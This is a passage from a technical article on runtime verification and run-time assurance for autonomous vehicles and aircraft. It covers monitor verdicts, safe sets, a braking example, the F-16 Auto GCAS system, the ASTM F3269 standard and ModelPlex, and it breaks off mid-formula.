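# Runtime verification of autonomous systems: what a monitored safety envelope guarantees and what it leaves unverified

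## What a runtime monitor checks and what a passed check means

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A program called a runtime monitor reads observations of the system, compares them with a written specification, and reports whether they agree. The system may be software, a network of sensors, or a machine that moves in the physical world. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, the research field grew out of a workshop that began in 2001, although people in other fields had studied monitoring under other names for much longer.

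For aircraft, cars and robots, the specification is usually an envelope, meaning a set of states, outputs or changes of state that the monitor accepts. A car's envelope might be every combination of speed and distance from which it can still brake in time. Checking this takes far less software than driving the car, so engineers may be able to prove something about the check even when they can prove very little about the driving software, as is often the case when that software contains neural networks.

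The guarantee is that the system avoids a specified kind of failure as long as it stays inside the envelope and the assumptions behind the envelope are true. Full-system safety is a larger claim, that the harm itself does not occur in the real world. How much larger depends on what the sensors measure, how well the designers' model fits the machine, and what happens after a check fails.

### Between testing and proof

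Engineers have two older ways to gain confidence in a system before they release it. They can test it by running it on inputs they choose and checking the results, or they can prove that it has certain properties. In model checking, a common form of proof, a program searches every possible run of a mathematical model of the system for one that breaks the specification.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" describes failures with a probability of about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. A proof covers rare cases as well as common ones, but only as the model represents them. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the car may crash even though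 the proof is correct.

Runtime verification checks the run in progress, on the real system under real conditions, rather than all possible runs. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, compare a monitor that stays in the finished product to "testing forever". The method can also work without a model of the system, which matters when the software includes library code whose source is unavailable. They see monitoring more as a complement to proof than a rival, because proofs often depend on assumptions about the environment that a monitor can check in operation. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) says that runtime verification gives more assurance than debugging-style tests but less than an exhaustive proof. It identifies the main concern as observability, meaning whether the monitor can observe the system's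 operation at the times that matter.

### Traces, properties and verdicts

A monitor receives a sequence of observations, called a trace, such as readings of speed and distance every tenth of a second. A property is the set of acceptable traces, and a specification is the formula or text that defines that set. Bartocci and colleagues stress the importance of choosing what to record, because a property can only concern what the trace contains. If nobody records the state of the road surface, no specification over that trace can require a dry road.

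At any moment the monitor has only a finite trace of a system that may run indefinitely, so its verdict depends on how the trace could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation has the property, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" if some do and others do not. Leucker and Schallhart argue strongly for the "undecided" verdict. They write that it would be misleading to call a rule such as "this bad event never happens" true merely because the event has not happened yet, since the next observation may break it. A good monitor in their sense gives a definite verdict as soon as no continuation could overturn it, and not before.

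Properties differ in which of these verdicts a monitor can reach from a finite observation. A safety property, such as "the car never comes within two metres of a pedestrian", requires that something bad never happens. Every violation occurs at some finite point and cannot be undone, so a monitor can report it when it occurs, but the monitor can never confirm from the trace alone that the property is satisfied. A monitor can confirm "the robot eventually reaches its dock" but can never refute it. For some properties, a monitor can do neither. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". After any finite trace, later events could still satisfy or violate this property, so the verdict stays undecided. If the system must instead grant each request within five seconds, a monitor can detect a failure when the deadline passes.

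Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, calls a property monitorable if, after every finite observation, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. All safety properties meet this condition, but many other formulas do not, even though it requires only that a verdict remain possible. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues repeated an earlier set of experiments and found that 44% of the formulas were not monitorable. When they graded violations by severity, all the formulas became monitorable. For example, a drone that wobbles at take-off in bad weather and then flies steadily has only mildly violated the rule "always stable", and a graded monitor can report both the early lapse and the recovery.

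An envelope avoids the problem because "the state stays in this set" is a safety property. But a passed check of a safety property means only that no violation has occurred so far, and engineers can't infer from the trace alone what will happen in the next second. To conclude more, they need a model of the system that rules out some of the possible continuations.

Bollig gives a small example of how a model of the system can change a monitor's verdict. A system repeats one signal until either an error or a special signal r occurs, then goes back to repeating the first signal forever. An observer who knows this can conclude on receiving r that no error will ever occur, whereas an observer without that knowledge cannot rule out a later error. With a model, a monitor can therefore give the verdict "satisfied" for a safety property, but that verdict is only as reliable as the model.

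### Why the monitor has to act early

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, it contains every combination of positions that meets this limit, at any speed. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the available control can keep the system within the rules from then on. An aircraft slightly more than 30 metres from its leader and closing fast is in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set if no available manoeuvre can keep it from coming closer than 30 metres.

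A monitor for an autonomous system has to check how close the state is to the edge of the safe set and trigger while the state is still inside, because a collision can't be undone the way a sorting program can discard a wrong answer before anyone uses it. If the monitor triggered only after the machine broke the rule, it would record the accident accurately but do nothing to prevent it.

This relies on invariance. A set is invariant under a controller if the state, once in the set, stays there as long as that controller is running. If designers can prove that a set within the constraint set is invariant under some simple controller, such as full braking, then checking that the state is in that set at one instant supports a claim about all later instants, which the bare trace could not do. The safe set depends on the controller and on the strength of the machine's actuators, so a car with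 better brakes has a larger one. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest safe set that any permissible control could achieve. Designers of complex machines often cannot compute it, so they use a smaller set, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

A monitor can test whether a state belongs to the safe set in two ways. Designers can work out the boundary in advance and give the monitor a formula to evaluate. Or the monitor can simulate at every step what would happen if the backup controller took over, and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state the designers know to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation suits complicated machines and changing surroundings better, but it relies more on accurate prediction, and predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. The monitor also tests only a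 finite number of points along the path, so it could miss a violation between two of them unless the designers add a margin.

A run-time assurance system combines a monitor with a means of replacing unsafe commands. In the classic design, the Simplex architecture, an unverified primary controller handles normal operation, and the system switches to a trusted backup controller when the monitor requires it. Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the backup and gains the features of the primary controller. The primary controller may be a human pilot or a neural network. Because the safety argument does not depend on it, engineers can change it without repeating the verification. Some newer designs alter the primary command as little as necessary instead of switching controllers. Simplex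 remains in favour, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models.

### A braking example

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The fallback is full braking. After the monitor orders it, a reaction time t passes before the brakes take hold, and in that time the car travels a distance vt. It then slows at a constant rate b, and needs a further v²/(2b) to come to rest. The monitor therefore accepts the state only if the gap d to the obstacle satisfies

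d ≥ vt + v²/(2b).

This inequality is the envelope. If t is 0 and b is 1, it reduces to the boundary that Hobbs and colleagues derive for a car in front of a wall.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a braking rate of 6 m/s², covers 10 m before it starts braking and 33.3 m while braking to a stop. The monitor therefore requires a gap of at least 43.3 m, and a gap of 50 m passes with 6.7 m to spare.

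Now suppose that ice on the road limits the car's braking to 3 m/s². The car needs 10 m plus 66.7 m, or 76.7 m, to stop. The instruments still show a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 50 m, and the monitor accepts the state because it still calculates with 6 m/s². Even if full braking began to act half a second after this check, the car would have only 40 m left to slow down. The square of its speed at the obstacle would be 20² − 2 × 3 × 40 = 160, giving an impact speed of about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. In practice, the monitor would not intervene until the gap had shrunk to 43.3 m, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 14.1 m/s.

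No component malfunctioned. The sensors were accurate, the arithmetic was right, and the inequality still holds for cars that can slow at 6 m/s². The braking rate is a hidden variable, meaning that it affects safety but the monitor does not observe it. The same formula gives how large a drop in braking rate the spare distance can absorb. A 50 m gap at 20 m/s is enough for any braking rate of at least 5 m/s², so the car can lose a sixth of its assumed braking power and still stop in time, provided that braking starts at the 50 m mark.

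### When safe and unsafe states give the same observation

The icy road example shows that a monitor cannot distinguish between states that produce the same observations. Its verdict depends only on what it observes, so if it observes the same speed and gap on a dry road and an icy one, it must give the same verdict for both, however sophisticated it is. If it accepts both states, it misses a violation on the icy road, and if it rejects both, it intervenes needlessly on the dry one.

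When a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same observation, randomizing the monitor's decision does not help. If the monitor rejects that observation with probability r, it misses the unsafe state with probability 1 − r and interferes with the safe one with probability r, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Designers can lower one error rate by raising the other, but they cannot reduce both without a new source of information.

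Even a monitor that remembers past readings can miss some errors. Bollig treats this case formally by comparing whole histories of observations. In one example system, a fault-free run emits the same signal at every step, and so does a run in which an invisible error occurs, so no observer can ever learn that the error took place. In a second system, the error always leads to a different signal shortly afterwards, from which the observer can infer that the error occurred.

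A car may be in either position. If the driver has just touched the brakes on ice, a monitor with a memory could compare the brake pressure with the loss of speed and conclude that the road is slippery. If the ice begins ten metres ahead, after an hour on dry asphalt, the history so far shows only a dry road. In a third system in the notes, the telltale signal always arrives after an error, but the delay has no upper limit. An engineer diagnosing last week's breakdown can tolerate that delay, but a car 50 m from an obstacle needs the information within a fraction of a second.

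So the designers have to choose between two policies. The monitor can reject whatever might be unsafe, which here means calculating with a braking rate of 3 m/s² in all weathers. At a gap of 50 m, this limits the car to 15.9 m/s, where dry-road braking would permit 21.7 m/s, so on dry days the car drives more slowly or brakes needlessly. This policy still assumes that the braking rate never falls below 3 m/s², which may be false on wet ice. Alternatively, the monitor can accept whatever might be safe, which keeps the car moving but misses the icy cases.

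Whether a missed detection or a false alarm is preferable depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift door. If the door fails to detect a person in its way, someone may be hurt, while a false alarm causes only a short delay, so the designers tolerate many false alarms. Designers can tolerate fewer when every intervention interrupts an important task, and people lose confidence in a system after too many false alarms.

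The other solution is better sensing. An instrument that measured road friction ahead of the car would give different readings for x and y, so the monitor could treat them differently. The same problem would remain for any dangerous and harmless states that the new instrument could not tell apart. It is therefore worth asking of any monitor which dangerous states produce the same observations as harmless ones, and how often those dangerous states are likely to arise.

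### The guarantee written out

A passed check supports the claim that, if the following four premises hold, a system that starts inside the envelope does not break the specified rule.

1. Sensing: the values that the monitor receives match the true ones, or differ from them by no more than the envelope allows for.

2. Model: the machine and its surroundings behave as the designers assumed. In the example, the car can slow at 6 m/s², it does not speed up during the reaction time, and the obstacle stays where it is.

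3. Timing: the monitor runs often enough, and its command takes effect within the time t.

4. Fallback: when a check fails, the backup controller does take over, and from the state in which it takes over it keeps the system within the rule.

The icy road broke the second premise, and the same example shows how much the others matter. If the distance sensor reads 50 m when the true gap is 40 m, the check passes, but the car reaches the obstacle at 6.3 m/s even if it brakes at once with full dry-road force. An extra half-second of delay from a true gap of 50 m has the same effect, because the car covers 10 m in that time. Designers must also include the interval between checks in t. With a check every 0.2 s, a car at 20 m/s can pass one check with no margin and be 4 m too close at the next. If the brakes do not respond at all, the car reaches the obstacle at 20 m/s even though the monitor raised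 the alarm correctly.

The sensing premise covers both the sensor and the channel that carries its readings to the monitor. Readings can get lost, repeated, corrupted or swapped on the way. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) sets out a logic for working out which properties can still be checked after each kind of damage. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and gaps in drone telemetry have produced spurious readings that forced engineers to adjust their monitors by hand. Whether such damage matters depends on the rule. If the rule is that the gap must never fall below 40 m, swapping two readings doesn't affect the result, but losing one may hide the only violation.

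Engineers can check some of the premises while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues mention tests for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for readings outside a reasonable range. They also describe models that include a bounded disturbance, so that the guarantee covers every machine whose behaviour stays within the bound. Zheng and colleagues want the designers of learned components to write down assumptions such as sensor quality, delay and operating conditions, and want a component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. Other methods test whether the observed motion still fits the model used in the proof. These runtime checks are useful, but each is itself a monitor, with its own observations and pairs of states it cannot distinguish. The monitor's code needs verification too, which is one reason advocates of Simplex prefer simple switching rules.

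A false premise does not necessarily lead to an accident. On the same ice, a car with a gap of 90 m would have stopped in time. But the implication gives no information when a premise is false, and the monitor may keep reporting a passed check.

The conclusion of the implication is also narrow. The rule in the example covers only the obstacle in front, not the lorry behind, whose driver may have no time to react when the car brakes hard. Hobbs and colleagues separately require the fallback to have no unacceptable effect on anything else the system has to keep safe. If the designers wrote no rule about traffic from behind, a car that stops short of the obstacle and gets hit by the lorry has stayed within its envelope.

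## Automatic ground collision avoidance and the aviation standard for run-time assurance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a run-time assurance system that has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters for more than a decade. Its primary controller is a human pilot. The system takes over for a few seconds to prevent one kind of accident, in which a working aircraft under the pilot's control flies into the ground. Such accidents occur when pilots lose consciousness under heavy acceleration, become disoriented, fix their attention on a target or have too much to do at once.

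The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. According to AFRL, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), also from AFRL, gives the same share of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. It does not limit the 26% to the F-16, so the two loss figures may cover different fleets.

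### The recovery of May 2016

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 G and more than 400 knots above the Arizona desert. The acceleration had drained the blood from the student's brain. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" three times, as the student passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000 feet. The student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had descended at an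 average of more than 900 feet per second, a rate at which it would fall 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

### The latest moment to act

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from GPS and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital database instead of measuring the ground ahead. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares that path with the terrain profile plus a buffer. According to the U.S. Air Force, the autopilot starts the recovery the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls at a nominal 5 G until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and then the pilot regains control. The monitor therefore works by simulating the backup controller, which has only one manoeuvre.

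The system waits this long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. The developers ranked the requirement "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, and Hobbs and colleagues write that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. During development, one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false fly-up.

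In 1995, researchers tested how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance to pilots. They asked pilots to dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and to pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They measured each recovery by its "time available", the longest the pilot could have delayed it, in seconds, and still missed the ground. From these flights they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

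A simplified calculation, much cruder than the one on board, shows how narrow the window is. If an aircraft dives at angle γ with constant speed V and pulls n G, the height it loses during the pull is

h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 240 m/s (about 470 knots), a 45-degree dive and a 5 G pull, h is 415 m. If the roll to wings level takes one second, the aircraft loses another 170 m, for a total of 585 m. Waiting 1.5 seconds costs 255 m at this rate of descent. A recovery that starts between 585 m and 840 m above the ground therefore both succeeds and avoids being a nuisance.

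If the aircraft can only manage 4 G, it needs 717 m. A recovery that starts at 840 m still clears the ground, but one that starts at 650 m, which would have been enough at 5 G, ends in a crash. An error of 100 m in the terrain database would have a similar effect. The buffer has to cover all such errors combined, and each metre added to it brings the system closer to interfering with normal low flying. Pilots can choose between a "norm" mode with buffers adequate for most flying and a "min" mode for very low flight, in which they accept less protection.

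### Saves, and conditions in which the system does not act

In development tests that ended in autumn 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. Installation on the F-16 fleet began in 2013. By 2016 more than 600 aircraft had the software, and the recovery in May of that year was the fourth confirmed save. In May 2020 Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s, as Defence Blog reported. That figure is now more than six years old. The system has also flown on the F-35 since 2019, and technicians at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico were maintaining its components in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

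These counts include only the occasions when the system worked. Estimating the share of ground collisions it prevents would also require counting the crashes of equipped aircraft in which it was switched off, was unavailable or acted too late.

The requirements imply some of the circumstances in which such a crash could happen. The automatic recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at an excessive angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), since the wing may then be unable to produce enough lift for the pull. It also must not start if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion and attitude, the autopilot might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery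 or turn the system off.

### The components in ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International published the first edition of its standard F3269 in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, but its first worked example is ground collision avoidance, including the version with a pilot on board. The table matches the standard's terms to that example.

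| Term in the standard | Role | In ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Has control in normal operation, without the usual evidence of reliability | The pilot |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data before the other components use them | Checks on navigation and terrain data |
| Safety Monitor | Detects approaching danger and selects the source of commands | Comparison of the predicted recovery path with the terrain |
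| RTA Switch | Passes commands from exactly one source | Transfer of control between pilot and autopilot |
| Recovery Function | Supplies commands that keep the aircraft within bounds | Roll to wings level and pull up |
| Predefined Bounds | Limits that the aircraft must never cross | Contact with the ground |
| Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold | Earlier limit at which recovery starts | Recovery path touches the terrain profile plus buffer |

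A trained pilot can be classed with unverified software because, as ASTM notes, human performance includes failure modes that a pilot's licence does not fully address.

The Input Manager discards or marks plainly invalid data, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. It also checks whether independent measurements agree with each other and with known models of behaviour. The first check would pass a heading of 90 degrees when the true heading is 120. The system needs a second source to catch that error, and designers can use voting among several sensors.

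While the aircraft stays within the trigger threshold, the Complex Function keeps control. Beyond it, a Recovery Function takes over, with three possible outcomes. The aircraft may return inside the threshold, after which the Complex Function can resume control, as in a successful ground avoidance manoeuvre. It may stay between the threshold and the Predefined Bounds, under the Recovery Function's control, for the rest of the operation. Or it may cross the Predefined Bounds, which by definition means the run-time assurance system has failed.

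Designers have to place the threshold far enough inside the bounds to leave time for the whole recovery. ASTM requires them to account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the manoeuvre, including detection, selection of a Recovery Function and switching. It also recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and measures against rapid switching back and forth.

### Coverage and what lies outside it

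A designer who follows the standard must work out where the protection applies. For each Recovery Function, the designer finds the set of operating points from which it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of points at which it can detect misbehaviour. In both cases the designer must be able to assure this at design time. The RTA System Coverage is then

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

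where the D_RF are the sets for the Recovery Functions and the D_M those for the monitors. A point is covered if at least one Recovery Function and at least one monitor work there.

An imaginary drone has two monitors, one working at heights from 30 to 300 m and the other from 200 to 500 m. Its Recovery Functions are a parachute that needs at least 100 m to open and an emergency landing program that works up to 50 m. The drone is covered only from 30 to 50 m and from 100 to 500 m, where a monitor and a Recovery Function both work. At 75 m a monitor would detect a fault that no Recovery Function could handle, and at 20 m the drone could land safely but no monitor would trigger the landing.

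ASTM points out that coverage can consist of separate pieces, as it does here. The drone cannot climb from one piece to the other without crossing the gap. According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, designers can deal with a gap either by developing more monitors or Recovery Functions or by prohibiting operation there. For this drone, a prohibition would mean staying below 50 m for the whole flight.

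The formula also doesn't require the monitor to choose a suitable Recovery Function. At 40 m, a monitor that detects the fault but orders the parachute would satisfy the formula, and the drone would still crash. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable Recovery Function at that point. The standard separately requires the Safety Monitor to select a suitable Recovery Function and to have a priority scheme for when several are available.

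According to ASTM, an RTA system bounds the aircraft's behaviour only within its coverage, D_RTA, and operation elsewhere is outside the scope of the standard. Designers must ensure that the system is used only within that coverage. Auto GCAS is older than the standard, but its exclusions can be sorted in the same way. The recovery manoeuvre is unavailable at very low speed, and the monitor is unreliable when navigation has failed. Landing is different because the monitor and the manoeuvre may both work, but an automatic pull-up would interfere with the approach. F-16 pilots therefore have to land safely without the system's protection.

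### Acceptable limits

ASTM defines a Safe State as "a condition where the Larger System is within acceptable limits". The Larger System is whatever contains the run-time assurance system, such as the aircraft or its propulsion system. It defines Predefined Bounds as the acceptable limits that keep the Larger System in a Safe State. The two definitions are circular, and neither includes a number.

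Designers have to derive the limits from a safety assessment, for which ASTM refers them to other documents. One designer might set a minimum ground clearance of 10 m and another 100 m, and both could comply with F3269, so the safety claim depends on the limits chosen.

Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* puts this problem first in a list drawn from NASA's work on monitors. Specifications should come from system-level requirements and assumptions that domain experts have validated. That is hard when the requirement is something people learn as children. A rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" must be made precise before a monitor can check it, and "do not behave erratically" is even harder to make precise. An engineer may turn the pedestrian rule into a requirement that the car keep five metres from any object in its path, but that may not be what the expert meant.

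Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with separate monitors for the ground and for a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft is about to break both limits, the system may avoid the ground first and take the aircraft across the geofence as a result. Whether this is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the geofence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop. The Air Force has taken this approach in a system that combines ground avoidance with avoidance of other aircraft, so that a manoeuvre to avoid a mid-air collision does not cause a crash into the ground.

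### Correctness of the monitor itself

The Complex Function can do without the usual certification evidence only because the other components ensure safety in its place. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components must therefore have the assurance level that the Complex Function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the Complex Function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and Recovery Function all need the highest assurance level in civil aviation.

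Goodloe's example is a monitor that checks whether two aircraft stay far enough apart, typically at least 5 nautical miles horizontally. NASA researchers had derived a formula for testing whether a planned manoeuvre preserves that distance, and had proved its properties with an interactive theorem prover. Goodloe's team wrote the formula in Copilot, a language for monitors, and proved many of the same properties again with an automatic tool. One property is that the result stays the same when the relative position and velocity both change sign, as they do when the other aircraft does the calculation. Without this symmetry, the two crews might get contradictory answers about the same encounter.

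Translating a correct specification into code can introduce errors. Copilot translates specifications into C code, and random testing of the translator revealed several bugs. The team then used a program verifier to prove that individual C functions compute what the specification requires. Another tool found a division by zero, caused by a variable that started at zero. A proof about the C program does not cover the binary code that the processor runs. The team tried a compiler with a correctness proof, but it did not support many of the processors in their experiments.

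The monitor must also keep working when the fault it is meant to detect occurs. If it shares a processor with the Complex Function, one memory error could disable both, so Goodloe's group runs monitors in separate partitions under an operating system that isolates programs from each other. Their monitors sample data at intervals, which disturbs the monitored software less than inserting code into it would, but they can miss a change if they sample too slowly. Adding monitors creates further risks. Several may trigger at once and start recoveries that interfere with each other, and an attacker who can fake a violation can force the aircraft into its fallback.

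In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues looked for errors in the specifications themselves. They work with Lola, a language for describing monitors as calculations on streams of sensor data. The German Aerospace Center has used Lola on an unmanned aircraft. The researchers added two annotations. Engineers use "assume" to state what the monitor may take for granted about its inputs, and "assert" to state what must then be true of its outputs. An automatic solver tries to prove that the assertions follow from the assumptions and the calculations, and otherwise produces a counterexample.

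Their main example has three recoveries for three phases of flight: braking during take-off, a parachute in flight, and a climb for another attempt during landing. The assertion is that the monitor never triggers two of them at once. The solver can prove this under two assumptions, one about the range of speed readings and the other that the aircraft never violates its geofence while landing. If the aircraft crosses the geofence on approach, the second assumption is false, and the monitor may trigger the parachute and the climb together.

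Baumeister and colleagues applied the method to ten specifications based on interviews with engineers. The specifications had already been tested with flight logs and simulations, and their authors considered them correct. The solver found errors in four. One calculation gave the fuel consumed instead of the fuel remaining, so an almost empty tank would have read as almost full. A check for frozen sensors could raise a false alarm if the first reading was exactly zero. In a fifth specification, two contingency measures could be active at once when the monitor rated two sensors as equally trustworthy.

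The method is sound, so if the solver accepts a specification, the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. It is not complete, because the solver sometimes rejects a specification that has no error. The method also takes the engineer's assumptions as given, so the researchers generate a second monitor that checks them in flight and evaluates the assertions only when an assumption has failed. In their experiments, this was up to 64% faster than checking everything at each step when all assumptions held, and up to 34% slower when all of them failed. Neither the proof nor the second monitor can show that the engineer asserted the right things, so a specification with a badly chosen altitude limit would pass.

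### The position of the regulators

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active. Compliance with an industry standard does not by itself entitle anyone to fly. The edition notes that, when it was written, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

Staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part in the revision. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues and contributed the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the run-time assurance system intervenes, and the pilot can take over as a second backup by disengaging the autopilot or moving the controls. This reverses the human's role in Auto GCAS. The example suggests that people within the FAA see run-time assurance as a plausible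 way to allow machine learning in the cockpit, but a staff contribution carries less weight than an agency decision to accept the standard as a means of compliance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, and has so far concentrated on the learned component. EASA classifies applications by the role they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a human, at Level 2 it cooperates with one and may act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, from 2024, relies on learning assurance, which is evidence that the data and the training process were sound, along with explainability and ethics-based assessment. Designers usually use run-time assurance to avoid having to produce all the evidence that learning assurance requires.

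EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which is to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft of the next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention run-time assurance.

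In Europe, the requirements for drones in EASA's "specific" category depend on the risk of the particular operation. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can reduce that risk by enforcing limits on altitude, speed or area. In a German study of low-altitude cargo delivery, the system terminates the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence. The aircraft may be lost, but this keeps it from flying on over a populated area and endangering people there.

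### When run-time assurance is worth having

The main argument for certification through run-time assurance is that it admits components that could not otherwise qualify. ASTM's examples are automotive parts with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, and commercial software whose source code is unavailable. One aim of the 2021 edition was to let manufacturers upgrade the Complex Function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers need not treat the Complex Function entirely as a black box and may claim partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

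That credit matters because a monitor does not make a bad primary controller acceptable. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for poor design, and Hobbs and colleagues also expect some confidence in the primary controller. If that controller constantly behaves unsafely, the aircraft will spend much of its time in recovery, and each recovery is another chance for a sensor, switch or actuator to fail.

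Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding run-time assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, when ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. It may be an unnecessary complication in a system that is neither safety-critical nor mission-critical. Run-time assurance adds components that can fail, evidence to produce for certification and openings for an attacker.

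Another difficulty is that run-time assurance needs a safe and simple fallback. Ground avoidance is a favourable case because terrain is fixed and the F-16 needs only one manoeuvre, which its pilots already know from training. Goodloe warns that in many other domains, building an assured fallback may be as difficult as building the adaptive algorithm it replaces. Run-time assurance would then save designers little of the work they had hoped to avoid.

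## Checking a running system against a proven model: ModelPlex

Under ASTM F3269, designers have to work out which condition a monitor should check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive that condition from a mathematical model of a controller and its physical surroundings, together with a proof that the model is safe. The resulting monitor checks at runtime whether the machine's latest behavior is possible under the model. Mitsch and Platzer call this agreement model compliance. As long as it lasts, the proof applies to the machine as well as to the model.

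Platzer's lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* list several ways a correct proof can fail to protect a real machine. The controller's code may differ from the controller in the model, and the physics may differ from the equations. The starting conditions may be so strict that nobody could ever switch the machine on. The safety condition may be the wrong one to prove. A monitor can test the starting conditions, the commands and the motion, but not whether the safety condition was the right choice.

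### Proving that every run is safe

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank. Suppose the tank must never hold more than 10 litres, a limit marked by a line a little below the rim. A controller measures the level and sets the flow at least once a second. The flow is positive when water runs in and negative when it drains.

The model of the tank repeats two steps. First, the controller picks any flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second, where x is the current level, m is the maximum level and ε is the longest time between decisions. Then the level changes at the rate f for at most ε seconds. The model doesn't specify the exact flow, so it covers every controller that stays within these limits. A run of the model fixes everything the model leaves open, including the flow and duration in each repetition.

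Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about models of this kind, which mix program steps with differential equations. An "all runs" statement means that a condition holds at the end of every run, whatever the controller picks. A "some run" statement means that at least one run ends with the condition true. For a model α and a condition ψ, logicians write these as [α]ψ and ⟨α⟩ψ, and α* stands for α repeated any number of times. Safety is an "all runs" statement:

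φ → [α*]ψ

If the starting condition φ holds, then ψ holds after every run of the model. For the tank, ψ is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and φ requires the same of the starting level. A positive flow f adds at most fε litres before the next decision, and the limit on f keeps that amount at or below m − x, the room left in the tank. So 0 ≤ x ≤ m is an invariant. A run can stop at any moment, so ψ also holds between decisions.

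### From the proof to a formula

A monitor that tested ψ itself would react too late, and testing the invariant is no better, since in this example it is the same condition. Mitsch and Platzer instead take two successive samples and test whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. If x, f and t are the level, flow and clock reading in the earlier sample and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are those in the later one, the test is

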